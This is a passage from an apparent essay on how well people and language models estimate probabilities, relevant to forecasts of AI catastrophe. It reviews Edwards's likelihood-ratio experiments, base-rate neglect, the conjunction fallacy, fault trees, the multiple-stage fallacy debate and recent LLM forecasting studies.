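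The 99 to 1 in the top row of the comparison seems to be an extrapolation along the fitted line, because the scale on Edwards's plots is marked only as far as 10 to 1 in favour of war. Edwards also admitted that his scenarios were less conclusive than he had intended. Each participant made 5,400 judgments, and people in every group treated at least nine reports in ten as neutral or nearly so. The ratio group gave a ratio stronger than 2 about 105 times per person, compared with 10 to 16 times in the other groups. Nearly all of the ratio group's extra confidence therefore came from a small minority of reports, which people in the other groups noticed but barely acted on.

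### Extreme answers and right answers

The simulation can't show whether the ratio group was more accurate. The experimenters wrote the reports and assembled the scenarios by intuition, so no correct probability of war existed. If war follows such evidence 80% of the time, the people who said 80% were right and the computer's estimate was much too high. Forecasts of 99% would then get an average Brier score of 0.39, worse than the 0.32 for forecasts of 80%. If war follows 99% of the time, the computer's estimate is much more accurate, with forecasts of 99% scoring 0.02 and forecasts of 80% scoring 0.09.

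Edwards knew about this problem and had a defence. Suppose someone draws five blue chips and one red from a mostly red bag. One person then says there is a 45% chance that the bag is mostly red, and another says 5%. The first estimate is closer to the truth, but with 70–30 bags Bayes's rule gives 3%, so the second person has made better use of the evidence. Edwards therefore preferred to compare systems by how little information each needed to reach the conclusion they eventually shared, provided that the system could also change direction easily.

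That standard favours any system that exaggerates. Multiplying the change in the running-odds group's log odds by about 2.4 would give nearly the same results as the computer, without asking anybody for a likelihood ratio. Edwards called his method at least twice as efficient as its nearest competitor, but by efficiency he meant only how far the odds moved.

The design was also unusually well suited to multiplying likelihood ratios. To avoid overlapping evidence, the experimenters made successive reports largely unrelated, and they told participants to think of a news wire on which most stories have nothing to do with the last one. Edwards accepted that this was the simulation's least realistic feature and might have favoured his method. News about AI, by contrast, often comes as a series of reports on the same development.

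### A test with known ratios

Lawrence Phillips provided the missing correct answers in a doctoral dissertation that Edwards included in his report. Phillips recruited six editors of the University of Michigan's student newspaper and used a computer to count the letter pairs that began and ended the words in their editorials. "Th" began words about 12 times as often as it ended them, while "or" ended words about three times as often as it began them. Each editor stated a ratio like this for 30 pairs, based on his sense of his own writing.

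The editors then imagined one bag filled with the beginnings of their words and another with the endings. Phillips showed them ten pairs drawn from one of the bags and asked for running odds on which bag it was. He repeated this 40 times. He could then compare the editors' odds with those obtained by multiplying their own stated ratios, and compare both with the correct answer.

The running odds were extremely conservative. When the letters came from the beginnings bag, the editors' odds were typically about a twentieth of the correct odds. When the letters came from the endings bag, their odds were less than a thousandth as strong as the correct odds. The editors seem to have watched for a few telltale pairs, especially "th" and "he", and ignored most of the others.

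Multiplying the editors' stated ratios did not by itself fix this. The editors had a moderate sense of which pairs were informative, with a correlation of about 0.6 between the logarithms of their second set of ratios and those of the true ones. But most of them also leaned towards beginnings. One editor's ratios implied that he would give a neutral pair a ratio of about 1.7, and over ten draws a lean of that size multiplies the odds by more than 200. Some of the combined odds therefore pointed to the wrong bag, and others were more extreme than the evidence justified. The combined ratios fell between the running odds, which were too close to even, and the correct answer, as Edwards had hoped, only after Phillips estimated each editor's lean and divided it out.

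Edwards summarised this as a clear victory for stated ratios, but Phillips could measure the editor's bias only because he knew the true ratios. A person who is slightly too alarmed by every piece of news about AI has the same bias, and nobody knows the true ratios needed to correct it. Most of the editors also understated how informative the pairs were, so even the corrected odds remained too cautious.

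Two earlier studies had given mixed results. In both, participants saw where enemy bombs had landed and judged which of three targets the bombers were aiming at. In the first, by Kaplan and Newman in 1963, a computer combining people's likelihoods gave the right target a high probability sooner than people did by themselves. In the second, that same year, Kaplan, Newman and Sarah Lichtenstein used a more complicated bombing pattern, and the method did slightly worse than direct judgment. Edwards's explanation is that the participants had apparently assumed a simpler pattern than the real one. Their likelihoods would then have been wrong, and combining them with Bayes's rule would not have corrected the error.

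### Seeing the running total

In the main simulation, the people who stated ratios never saw the probabilities their answers implied. Edwards suspected they would behave differently if they could, so he brought back 11 of the students to test this. Six saw the current probabilities change as they entered their ratios, and five did not. All 11 worked through nine scenarios, most of which he had revised to make them more conclusive.

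The two groups again agreed on direction, but the log odds of those who saw the total moved only about 65% as far (the fitted slope was 0.647). Edwards inferred that people chose ratios partly to produce the total they wanted. One erratic participant in this group gave far more large ratios than anyone else, and the gap would have been wider without him. With 11 people, though, individual differences could explain much of the gap.

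This experiment had no known correct answer, so it could not show whether adjusting the ratios made the estimates better or worse. A person who sees the total reach 99% may realise that several items overlap and tone them down, which would improve the estimate. But someone who adjusts the ratios until the total feels right has gone back to holistic judgment, and the list of ratios makes that judgment look better supported than it is. This is easy to do when estimating AI risk in a spreadsheet, because the final figure changes as each ratio is entered. Hiding the total until all the ratios are in would be a simple precaution.

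### Why people move too little

The case for the stated-ratio method depends on what causes conservatism. If people judge each piece of evidence correctly but combine the pieces badly, a computer can combine their stated ratios for them. If they misjudge the evidence itself, their stated ratios will contain the same mistake. If they form reasonable opinions but report them badly, a better response scale would be enough, and they wouldn't need to state ratios.

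There is evidence for all of these explanations. The radar participants were shown every likelihood, so their errors must have come from combining the numbers or reporting the result. Phillips's editors did worse when they gave running odds than when they stated ratios for the same letter pairs, which also suggests they had trouble combining the evidence. Most of their ratios were also too weak, so they were misreading the evidence to some extent.

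People may average new evidence with their current opinion instead of adding it. Someone who is 90% confident may drop to 85% after seeing mildly supportive evidence, because the evidence seems weaker than their current opinion. That violates Bayes's rule, under which any likelihood ratio above 1 must raise the estimate. Experiments in the 1980s found people revising their estimates in the wrong direction, in a way that averaging explains well.

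The response scale matters too, since percentages make equally strong evidence look unequal. Phillips and Edwards found that estimates came closest to Bayes's rule when people gave odds on a logarithmic scale. In another experiment, people bid for a bet that paid 100 points if a particular urn was the right one, and their bids were less conservative than their choices from a table of bets. However, the scale is unlikely to explain the main result of the war simulation, because the running-odds group used the same apparatus, with the same logarithmic scales, as the group that stated ratios.

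### Neglected base rates

Around 1970 other psychologists began to report what looks like the opposite error. In a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a taxi has caused an accident at night in a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the taxi was blue. The prior odds of blue are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, which gives odds of 60 to 85, or a probability of 41%. People who answer 80% are repeating the witness's reliability and ignoring how rare blue taxis are, an error called base-rate neglect.

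The same people can react too little to evidence in one problem and too much in another. Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, analysed the answers that 48 people had given in 1988 to 12 problems with the same mathematical structure. They relied on the prior and reacted too little to the evidence when the problem concerned balls drawn from urns, but relied on the evidence and neglected the base rate when it concerned taxis and witnesses. Presenting the numbers as frequencies instead of probabilities, which earlier research had recommended, made no difference.

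A single answer often doesn't reveal why someone's estimate is wrong. A person who says 60% where Bayes's rule gives 80% may have underrated the evidence, or may never have believed the prior that the experimenter supplied. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, addressed this problem by having people draw their beliefs as bar charts. Participants first drew how likely each possible proportion of red chips in a bag seemed, then saw five chips and drew the chart again. Most of them largely disregarded the first chart when they drew the second (base rate neglect), and many also gave the chips too little weight (conservatism). The two errors showed no apparent connection within individuals.

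Stating likelihood ratios removes one source of base-rate neglect, because the calculation requires a prior even if the person would otherwise have overlooked it. Howe and colleagues found that people neglected the prior less when researchers gave it to them explicitly. However, most of these experiments supply a prior that everyone can accept, and no such prior exists for AI catastrophe.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

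Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, propose a model that accounts for both over-reaction and under-reaction to evidence. In this model, people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely, so they react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, and react correctly at some strength in between. Both errors grow as perception becomes less precise.

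Figures that Edwards reprinted from the poker-chip experiments fit this well. Twelve participants gave odds for three kinds of bag, and the average size of their updates shows what likelihood ratio they were in effect giving each chip.

| Make-up of the bags | True ratio per chip | Ratio implied by people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 70–30 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 85–15 | 5.7 | 1.7 |

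People treated an almost uninformative chip and a highly informative one as nearly equal evidence. They gave too little weight to the strong evidence and slightly too much to the weak.

Small overestimates of likelihood ratios compound when a person lists many weak considerations about AI. Suppose someone starts with a 5% estimate of catastrophe and has ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a true likelihood ratio of 1.1. The estimate should rise to 12%, but if the person assigns each piece a ratio of 1.3, it rises to 42%. A holistic forecaster may also overrate weak evidence, but is less likely to do so ten separate times and multiply the results.

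People sometimes over-react to weak evidence, which also complicates the usual reading of the war simulation. Edwards assumed that the groups reporting running odds and probabilities were too cautious, as people had been with informative poker chips. But his scenarios consisted almost entirely of weak reports, so the group whose odds moved furthest may have been the least accurate. However, participants treated most of the reports as completely neutral, which doesn't suggest over-reaction, so it is unclear which group was most accurate.

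### Formulas against clinicians

A much larger body of research compares formulas with expert judgment. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) distinguish two ways of making predictions from facts about a person, such as test scores and life history. In clinical prediction, which is another name for holistic judgment, experts think the facts over informally, sometimes with colleagues, and reach a conclusion. In mechanical prediction, an explicit procedure such as an equation produces the answer.

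Paul Meehl had reviewed 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the expert. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues later combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. These methods did substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33 to 47%, depending on the analysis).

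These results support the idea that people are poor at combining evidence, but they don't show that stated ratios would be accurate. Researchers had mostly fitted the formulas to cases whose outcomes they already knew. If a test score has rarely predicted relapse in past patients, the formula gives it little weight, however striking it looks to a psychiatrist. Someone who writes down a likelihood ratio for a new result in AI research has no past catastrophes to base it on.

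Jack Sawyer, who reviewed about 40 studies in 1963, distinguished collecting data from combining it, and this distinction fits Edwards's work better. Sawyer suggested that clinicians might be most useful as sensitive measuring instruments whose readings a formula then combines, which is how Edwards used his participants. The comparisons of formulas with clinicians support leaving the combining to a formula, and the experiment with the student editors shows that people's judgments may need calibrating.

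### Language models as the source of likelihoods

Researchers have recently revived Edwards's design with language models in place of the students. A model can judge one report at a time without fatigue, and researchers can run it on hundreds of questions whose answers soon become known. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes one such system, LEAP, in which a language model gives a likelihood for each piece of evidence and a fixed rule combines these with an explicit prior. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compares a similar procedure with a model that updates its forecast holistically. The procedure's designers hid the current probability from the model when asking for likelihoods so that the running total could not influence the answers, a precaution Edwards had recommended for people.

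*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest results. Its system, AuditForecast, first looks for a quantitative model suited to the question and uses it to calculate a base probability. If the question is whether a share price will pass some threshold, the quantitative model might be a standard model of price movements. A language model then searches for relevant facts that the calculation leaves out, checks that they don't overlap, and gives each one an odds multiplier. Software then multiplies the base odds by these numbers.

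The researchers tested it on 831 questions that resolved in April and May 2026, mostly from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. They compared it with an ordinary search agent, which uses the same language model but reads the evidence, discusses it in prose and gives a probability. Their Brier scores count the squared error for only one of the two possible outcomes, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the language model, the scores were as follows.

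| Source of questions | Holistic agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| FutureX, a forecasting benchmark | 0.127 | – | 0.092 |

AuditForecast also beat the holistic agent when run with two other language models, but with those models it did not beat the Kalshi market. These results are better evidence for the stated-ratio method than the war simulation, because the questions had known answers. But most of the improvement may have come from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether some value would pass a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and the odds multipliers improved this only to 0.094. Two specialised statistical models scored about 0.124.

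A smaller test on 37 events came closer to isolating the effect of how the factors were combined. The system scored 0.0764 as designed (lower is better) and 0.0815 when the language model instead weighed all the factors in prose and named a probability. Multiplying without the check for overlap scored 0.0824, slightly worse than the prose judgment. These differences are all in the direction theory predicts, but they are small, and with 37 events a few surprising outcomes could reverse them.

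AuditForecast records every multiplier, so the researchers could check its forecasts for mistakes more closely than anyone could check a holistic forecast. They had a language model judge the forecasts about share prices with hindsight. It rated 73% of the multipliers as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size, and the errors in size were much more often overstatements than understatements. The judge also found omissions. News of a ceasefire involving Iran drove much of the market on 22 April, but the system listed it as a factor in only about half of its forecasts, even though its search had often found the news.

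Overstatement appears again in biology. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave language models a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell, then revealed up to 16 related experimental results one at a time. The models judged holistically, stating an updated probability after each result. The researchers then calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each change to measure how much weight the model had given that result.

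Every model updated too much. In the worst case, the changes in log odds were about eight times too large, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 moved the odds more than sevenfold. Two leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were reasonably good at ranking true hypotheses above false ones, but their Brier scores were no better than answering 50% every time would give. Like Edwards's participants, they got the direction of the evidence roughly right but not the size of the update, which was too large for the models and too small for the participants.

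On current events, language models may have the opposite fault and update too little. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared models' forecasts with those of a human forecasting community before and after news stories. According to *Hearsay or Fact?*, the paper concluded that the models' updates were too small. Giving the models all the news since the first forecast, instead of only the latest story, did not consistently help. The comparison was with people's forecasts, not with outcomes, so the two results don't strictly conflict. They suggest that a correction that works for one kind of evidence may not work for another.

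Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding it for accurate probabilities, and one trained version then updated by nearly the right amount. The version with the best Brier score, 0.177, still made updates more than twice as large as they should have been, so a forecaster can be accurate overall without judging single pieces of evidence well. Rescaling a model's probabilities afterwards improved calibration almost as much as training did. Both methods require thousands of hypotheses whose truth is already known, so neither can be used for AI catastrophe.

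## Experiments on splitting an event into steps and cases

Edwards's experiments split up the evidence, but other psychologists have studied the effect of splitting up the event itself, as a premise chain does. They asked people to judge how likely an event was with and without the steps that might lead to it, or with and without a list of the ways it could happen. The answers often changed with the description, in ways that violate probability theory.

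### Stories with added detail

The probability of "A and B" can never exceed the probability of A, because A happens whenever both happen. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports that people easily break this rule. Its best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, and people seem to judge how well each statement fits her instead of how many women it covers.

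The same thing happens with forecasts. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The researchers asked about oil consumption in the same way, and gave students a similar question about a flood. The table shows the geometric means of the estimates.

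| Event in 1983 | Event alone | Added cause | Event with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

The forecasters who read about Poland gave an invasion and a break in relations together more than three times the probability that others gave a break alone. The inconsistency is even larger than this ratio suggests, because relations could also have broken down without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people find it more natural to ask how likely a break would be after an invasion, and that this high figure then raises their estimate of both events happening.

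Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the experiment can't show which group was further from the truth. The invasion story may have made a break seem too likely, but those who read the bare question may also have given too low a figure because they didn't think of Poland. Someone who has just read a detailed story about an AI system escaping from a laboratory is like the forecasters who read the invasion story, and someone who answers a one-line survey question about catastrophe by 2100 is like those who read the bare question.

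### Whether people misread the question

The main objection to the Linda problem is that people may take "bank teller", when it appears next to "bank teller and feminist", to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. It would then be reasonable to answer that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of removing this ambiguity. When people rated each statement on a nine-point scale, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The figure fell to 57% when the shorter statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and was 56% when people chose which statement to bet on for $10. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale. Misreading and carelessness therefore explain some of the original 85%, but probably not most of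 it.

The objection doesn't apply to the forecasts. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that a person who sees only the statement about suspended relations has no reason to read it as "suspension but no invasion".

Wording matters more in problems about numbers of people. In another experiment, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five percent wrongly gave a higher figure for the second group. When students were told that the survey covered 100 men and estimated how many fitted each description, only 25% made this error. The rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating how many were over 55 and had had a heart attack.

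Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people helps us picture one group inside another. Other psychologists have suggested that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible", while "how many of the 100" has only one. On that view, people commit the fallacy partly because they misunderstand "probable". Under either explanation, it seems sensible to ask a forecaster how many of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe, though imaginary futures may be harder to count than men in a survey.

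Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they designed their problems to produce errors, so a rate of 85% doesn't show how often people make this mistake in ordinary life. They also thought that splitting up a judgment gives some protection against this mistake. A forecaster who multiplies the chance of an invasion by the chance of a break after one can't get a figure higher than the chance of the invasion. That forecaster might still underestimate the chance of a break from any cause, because the chain covers only one way for it to happen.

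### Many steps and many routes

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had already found a more general pattern. She had people choose between bets whose true probabilities she knew, one on a single event and the other on a series of events. People overrated bets that required every event in a series to happen, and underrated bets that required at least one to happen. In both cases, their judgments stayed too close to the probability of a single event in the series.

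Suppose one bet pays if someone draws a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Another pays if they draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, again putting the marble back. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 52%. But a person who estimates these chances by starting from 90% and 10%, and adjusts too little, will strongly prefer the first.

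In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates (1989) found an even cruder version of the second mistake. People often judged "A or B" to be less likely than A or B alone. They hadn't read "or" as "one but not both", and their answers looked like an average of the two probabilities. But averaging can't explain every error of this type. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about a student running a mile, 48% of participants ranked two results together as more likely than either alone, whereas an average would have fallen between them.

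These findings suggest that people who judge AI risk holistically will overestimate it if they picture a catastrophe that needs seven things to go wrong in sequence, particularly if each step is easy to believe, and underestimate it if they picture one that could happen in any of seven unlikely ways. The same person may picture it both ways at different times.

### Branches that nobody misses

Engineers often have to estimate the risk from a system that has no long record of accidents, such as a new type of nuclear reactor. One of their tools is the fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible failures into branches and smaller branches. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested what happens when a tree is incomplete.

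The experiment used an event that most drivers understand, a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery, fuel system, ignition and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. Both trees came with a warning that the list probably didn't cover everything.

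Anyone who noticed what was missing should have moved those failures into "all other problems". In one of the shortened trees, described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), that category should have risen from 7.8% of failures to 46.8%, but it only doubled. People assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. Garage mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

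Presenting one branch as two had the opposite effect, making that source of trouble seem more important. Adding detail made little difference, whether to some branches or to the whole tree. People's judgments therefore seem to depend less on the amount of detail than on which possibilities are listed separately.

Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory from results like these in *Support Theory* (1994), which proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. "A death by accident" and "a death by car crash, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same thing, but the second description usually gets a higher probability because it brings more examples to mind. Replacing a general description with a list of cases is called unpacking. Unpacking the alternative to an event lowers the event's judged probability.

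So a survey could raise respondents' estimates by asking about a catastrophe "through an engineered pandemic, a war, a gradual loss of control or any other cause". It could lower them by listing ways a catastrophe might be avoided, such as slow progress, strict regulation or a technical solution.

The theory also predicts that people's probabilities for "yes" and "no" will add up to 100%, while their probabilities for three or more separate cases will add up to more than their probability for the whole. The experiments confirmed both predictions, although the second effect was weaker when people judged frequencies. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of none therefore looks consistent until someone asks about five separate causes and the forecaster gives each one 4%, for a total of 20%.

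It isn't obvious which of those answers is better. If the forecaster had forgotten some of the causes, 20% may be an improvement. If 4% was just the smallest number that felt natural, 20% is too high, and dividing the causes further would make it worse. The fault-tree study doesn't show which is better, because it compared people's answers with one another rather than with repair records.

### Splitting an unknown quantity

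The best evidence in favour of splitting comes from a different task, estimating quantities. Most people have no idea how many car tyres a country throws away each year, but they can make a fair guess at the number of cars, the number of tyres on each and how long a tyre lasts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon tested this approach in 1975 by asking some people for quantities directly and others for the parts, which the researchers then combined. Splitting generally gave more accurate answers, and it helped most when people knew little about the total. Donald MacGregor later reviewed such studies and concluded that splitting helps with quantities that are very large or very uncertain, but can do harm with quantities that people already know reasonably well.

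Splitting an estimate into parts works for tyres because people know the parts better than the whole. The risk of AI catastrophe is uncertain too, but it is far from clear that anyone knows the steps in a premise chain better than the overall risk. One such step is how likely people are to lose control of a badly designed AI system if they have built one.

Errors in probabilities are also less likely to cancel than errors in quantities. A person can overestimate the number of cars by a factor of 2 as easily as underestimate it, and a mistake in one direction may offset a mistake elsewhere. But if the true probability of a step is 95%, a person can overestimate it by a factor of at most 1.05, because no probability can exceed 100%, while an underestimate has no such limit. An estimate of 60% makes the product about a third too low, and overestimating another near-certain step cannot make up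 for that. Careless guesses about a chain of likely steps therefore tend to make the final probability too low.

Each probability in a chain is also conditional on the earlier steps, whereas the number of cars in a country doesn't depend on what we assume about tyres. A famous forecast of an American election shows how hard these conditional probabilities are to judge.

### Six stages of doom

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages Silver said Trump had to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. In a passage reprinted by Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explained that a 50% chance at each stage gives Trump a 2% chance overall. The product is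 closer to 1.6%.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, used the forecast as an example of a mistake he thought was common. He describes it as listing several stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability and multiplying them to get a small number. He thinks this can make almost anything look improbable, including things that go on to happen.

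One problem is that people don't take the earlier stages as given when they judge the later ones. In 2015 Silver could imagine Trump reaching the last two stages, but he was probably still picturing the weak candidate he then thought Trump was. A candidate who has got through four stages is probably stronger than that. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should allow for this will adjust too little, because imagining a surprising event changes people's minds less than seeing it happen.

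Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is strong, in which case he passes each stage with 90% probability, and a 90% chance that he is weak, in which case he passes each with 45% probability. If we know nothing about the other stages, he has about a 50% chance of passing any one of them. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong.

| Stage | Chance of passing, given the earlier successes | Chance of getting this far |
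|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 53% | 26% |
| 3 | 59% | 15% |
| 4 | 66% | 10% |
| 5 | 74% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 80% | 6.1% |

The correct answer is 6%, almost four times the result of multiplying six stages at 50% each. Once the candidate has passed four stages, his chance of passing the other two is 59%, compared with 25% if the stages were independent. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* also criticizes Silver for treating the stages as independent when success in one changes the odds in the next.

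Chains also give wrong estimates when some of the stages aren't required. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, so the sixth stage was hardly a separate obstacle. In other cases, people overlook a second route to the same result. Someone who wants a low estimate also has an incentive to keep adding stages.

Yudkowsky also complains that people prefer moderate numbers. Six stages at 70% each multiply to about 12%, while six at 90% multiply to about 53%. Saying 70% when 90% is right hardly seems a serious error in any one stage, but over six stages it makes the total too low by a factor of 4.5, and over twelve by a factor of 20. The market price of about 75% in March 2016 implied something like 90% for one of Trump's remaining stages and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky remarks that these figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support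 them.

This reluctance to give extreme numbers is plausible and fits the conservatism of Edwards's participants, but Yudkowsky offers no data, and some experiments point the other way. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and how sure they were. They gave odds above 50 to 1 for more than half of their answers. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. So people do give extreme probabilities, often when they aren't justified. They may be more timid about a hypothetical stage of a political campaign than about a fact they think they remember, but that doesn't justify assuming that every 70% in a chain should be 90%.

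Trump's nomination also doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. In a later article quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 2% had been too low and that 10 or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". The nomination favours a forecast of 12% over one of 2% by a likelihood ratio of only 6. The gap between 25% and 75% after four stages is more informative, because it concerns the step of the calculation where the theory predicts a mistake. Silver's use of the same figure for all six stages suggests that he was roughly expressing a conclusion he had already reached, rather than judging each stage separately. If so, the case is weak evidence about people who work through each stage carefully.

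### Whether multiplication is the mistake

There is nothing wrong with the arithmetic. For any events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This rule holds for any number of steps, however closely the events depend on one another. The product is right if each factor is right, so if a chain gives a bad answer, some factor must be wrong or the chain must leave out part of the event.

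Jeff Kaufman made a similar defence after Yudkowsky called his estimate for cryonics an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had listed the things that could prevent a frozen person from being revived and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he replies that each probability was conditional on the earlier problems not occurring, and that he left out other routes to revival because he thought them far less likely than the main one. He also denies wanting a low answer, saying he had hoped cryonics would work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

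Kaufman concedes that it is very hard to imagine several surprising steps and then judge the next one as if he had seen them happen. A comment published with Yudkowsky's post shows how this could affect Kaufman's estimate. His numbers imply only about a 3% chance that a person is frozen successfully and stays frozen. If that happens, a likely reason is that cryonics has become a large and successful industry, which would make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. To be consistent, Kaufman would have to reconsider nearly all of the later probabilities with that in mind.

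Kaufman's best argument is that two bad examples don't show that a method usually fails. Businesses routinely estimate what fraction of website visitors will buy something by multiplying the fractions that complete each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. That is a fair point, but businesses can count how many visitors complete each step, so their success shows only that multiplying works when the numbers are good. There are no such records for the steps towards an AI catastrophe, so the estimate depends on how well people can judge hypothetical steps, which Kaufman himself finds hard.

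### Many routes to disaster

The same mistakes can make a disaster look too likely. Someone may argue that AI could cause a catastrophe in ten ways, each with a 5% chance, so the chance of at least one is 40%. This calculation multiplies the chances of avoiding each one, so it is a premise chain for safety. Anything that makes the estimated probability of such a chain too low will make the estimated risk of catastrophe too high.

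Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is dangerous in some basic way. If it is, each of the ten routes has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, and otherwise none of them does. Each route then has a 5% chance overall, as in the argument, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is just under 10%, not 40%. If nine of the routes have not led to catastrophe, AI is almost certainly not dangerous in this way, and the tenth adds very little risk. The argument repeats Silver's mistake of not taking the earlier cases as given.

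People's reluctance to use extreme numbers also inflates the total estimate. If the ten routes are independent and each has a true probability of 1%, the total risk is 9.6%. Someone who gives each route 5%, because that feels as low as one can reasonably go, will get a total of 40%.

The same way of assigning probabilities can produce a low or a high estimate of risk. If a person gives each step a 70% chance, the risk is 12% when catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and 88% when safety requires six things to go right. Both chains might sound reasonable to an audience, but they can't both be right, since the first implies an 88% chance of safety and the second implies 12%. Anyone who multiplies probabilities this way can check the result by also writing the opposite chain and seeing whether the probabilities of catastrophe and safety add up to 100%.

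### The likely direction of error

These experiments suggest that holistic estimates of AI risk can be either too high or too low. A person who answers a short question without considering how a catastrophe might happen will probably overlook some routes, as the students overlooked missing branches, so their estimate will tend to be too low. Someone with one detailed story in mind will tend to overrate that story, but whether their total is too high depends on how much they neglect everything else.

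The direction of the error is easier to predict for a long chain of steps that all have to happen. Multiplying the probabilities corrects the tendency to overrate detailed stories, but the total is pushed down when people give likely steps too low a probability, don't update on the earlier steps having happened, or leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith later more than doubled his estimate from six premises, which is at least the direction this would suggest. The total can still be too high if the author finds each step too convincing. If the true probability of each of six steps is 70% and the author says 90%, the result will be too high by the same factor of 4.5.

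A long list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive should have the opposite bias and overestimate the risk. So if a sceptic's chain of steps to catastrophe gives a 1% risk and a pessimist's list of conditions for survival gives 90%, some of the gap may come from which outcome each chose to split up.

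## Likelihood ratios on real questions: CIA analysts and the origin of COVID-19

In 1967 the CIA began trying the stated-ratio method on real crises, which eventually have right answers, unlike Edwards's war simulation. More than fifty years later, an Israeli entrepreneur bet $100,000 on a version of the same method in a debate about where COVID-19 came from.

### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

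Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes a test in which the CIA went back over the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The two hypotheses were that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba and that it would send only other military aid. The starting odds for January 1962 were 10 to 1 against missiles. The Soviet Union had never sent such weapons abroad, and aerial photographs had not confirmed any of the more than 200 reports of missiles on the island.

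Each piece of evidence from that year then got a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating between 0 and 1. The ratio was raised to the power of the rating, so doubtful reports counted for less. For example, Cubans had reportedly hinted that their country would be much stronger by September. This report got a ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5, so its adjusted ratio was the square root of 1.5, or about 1.2.

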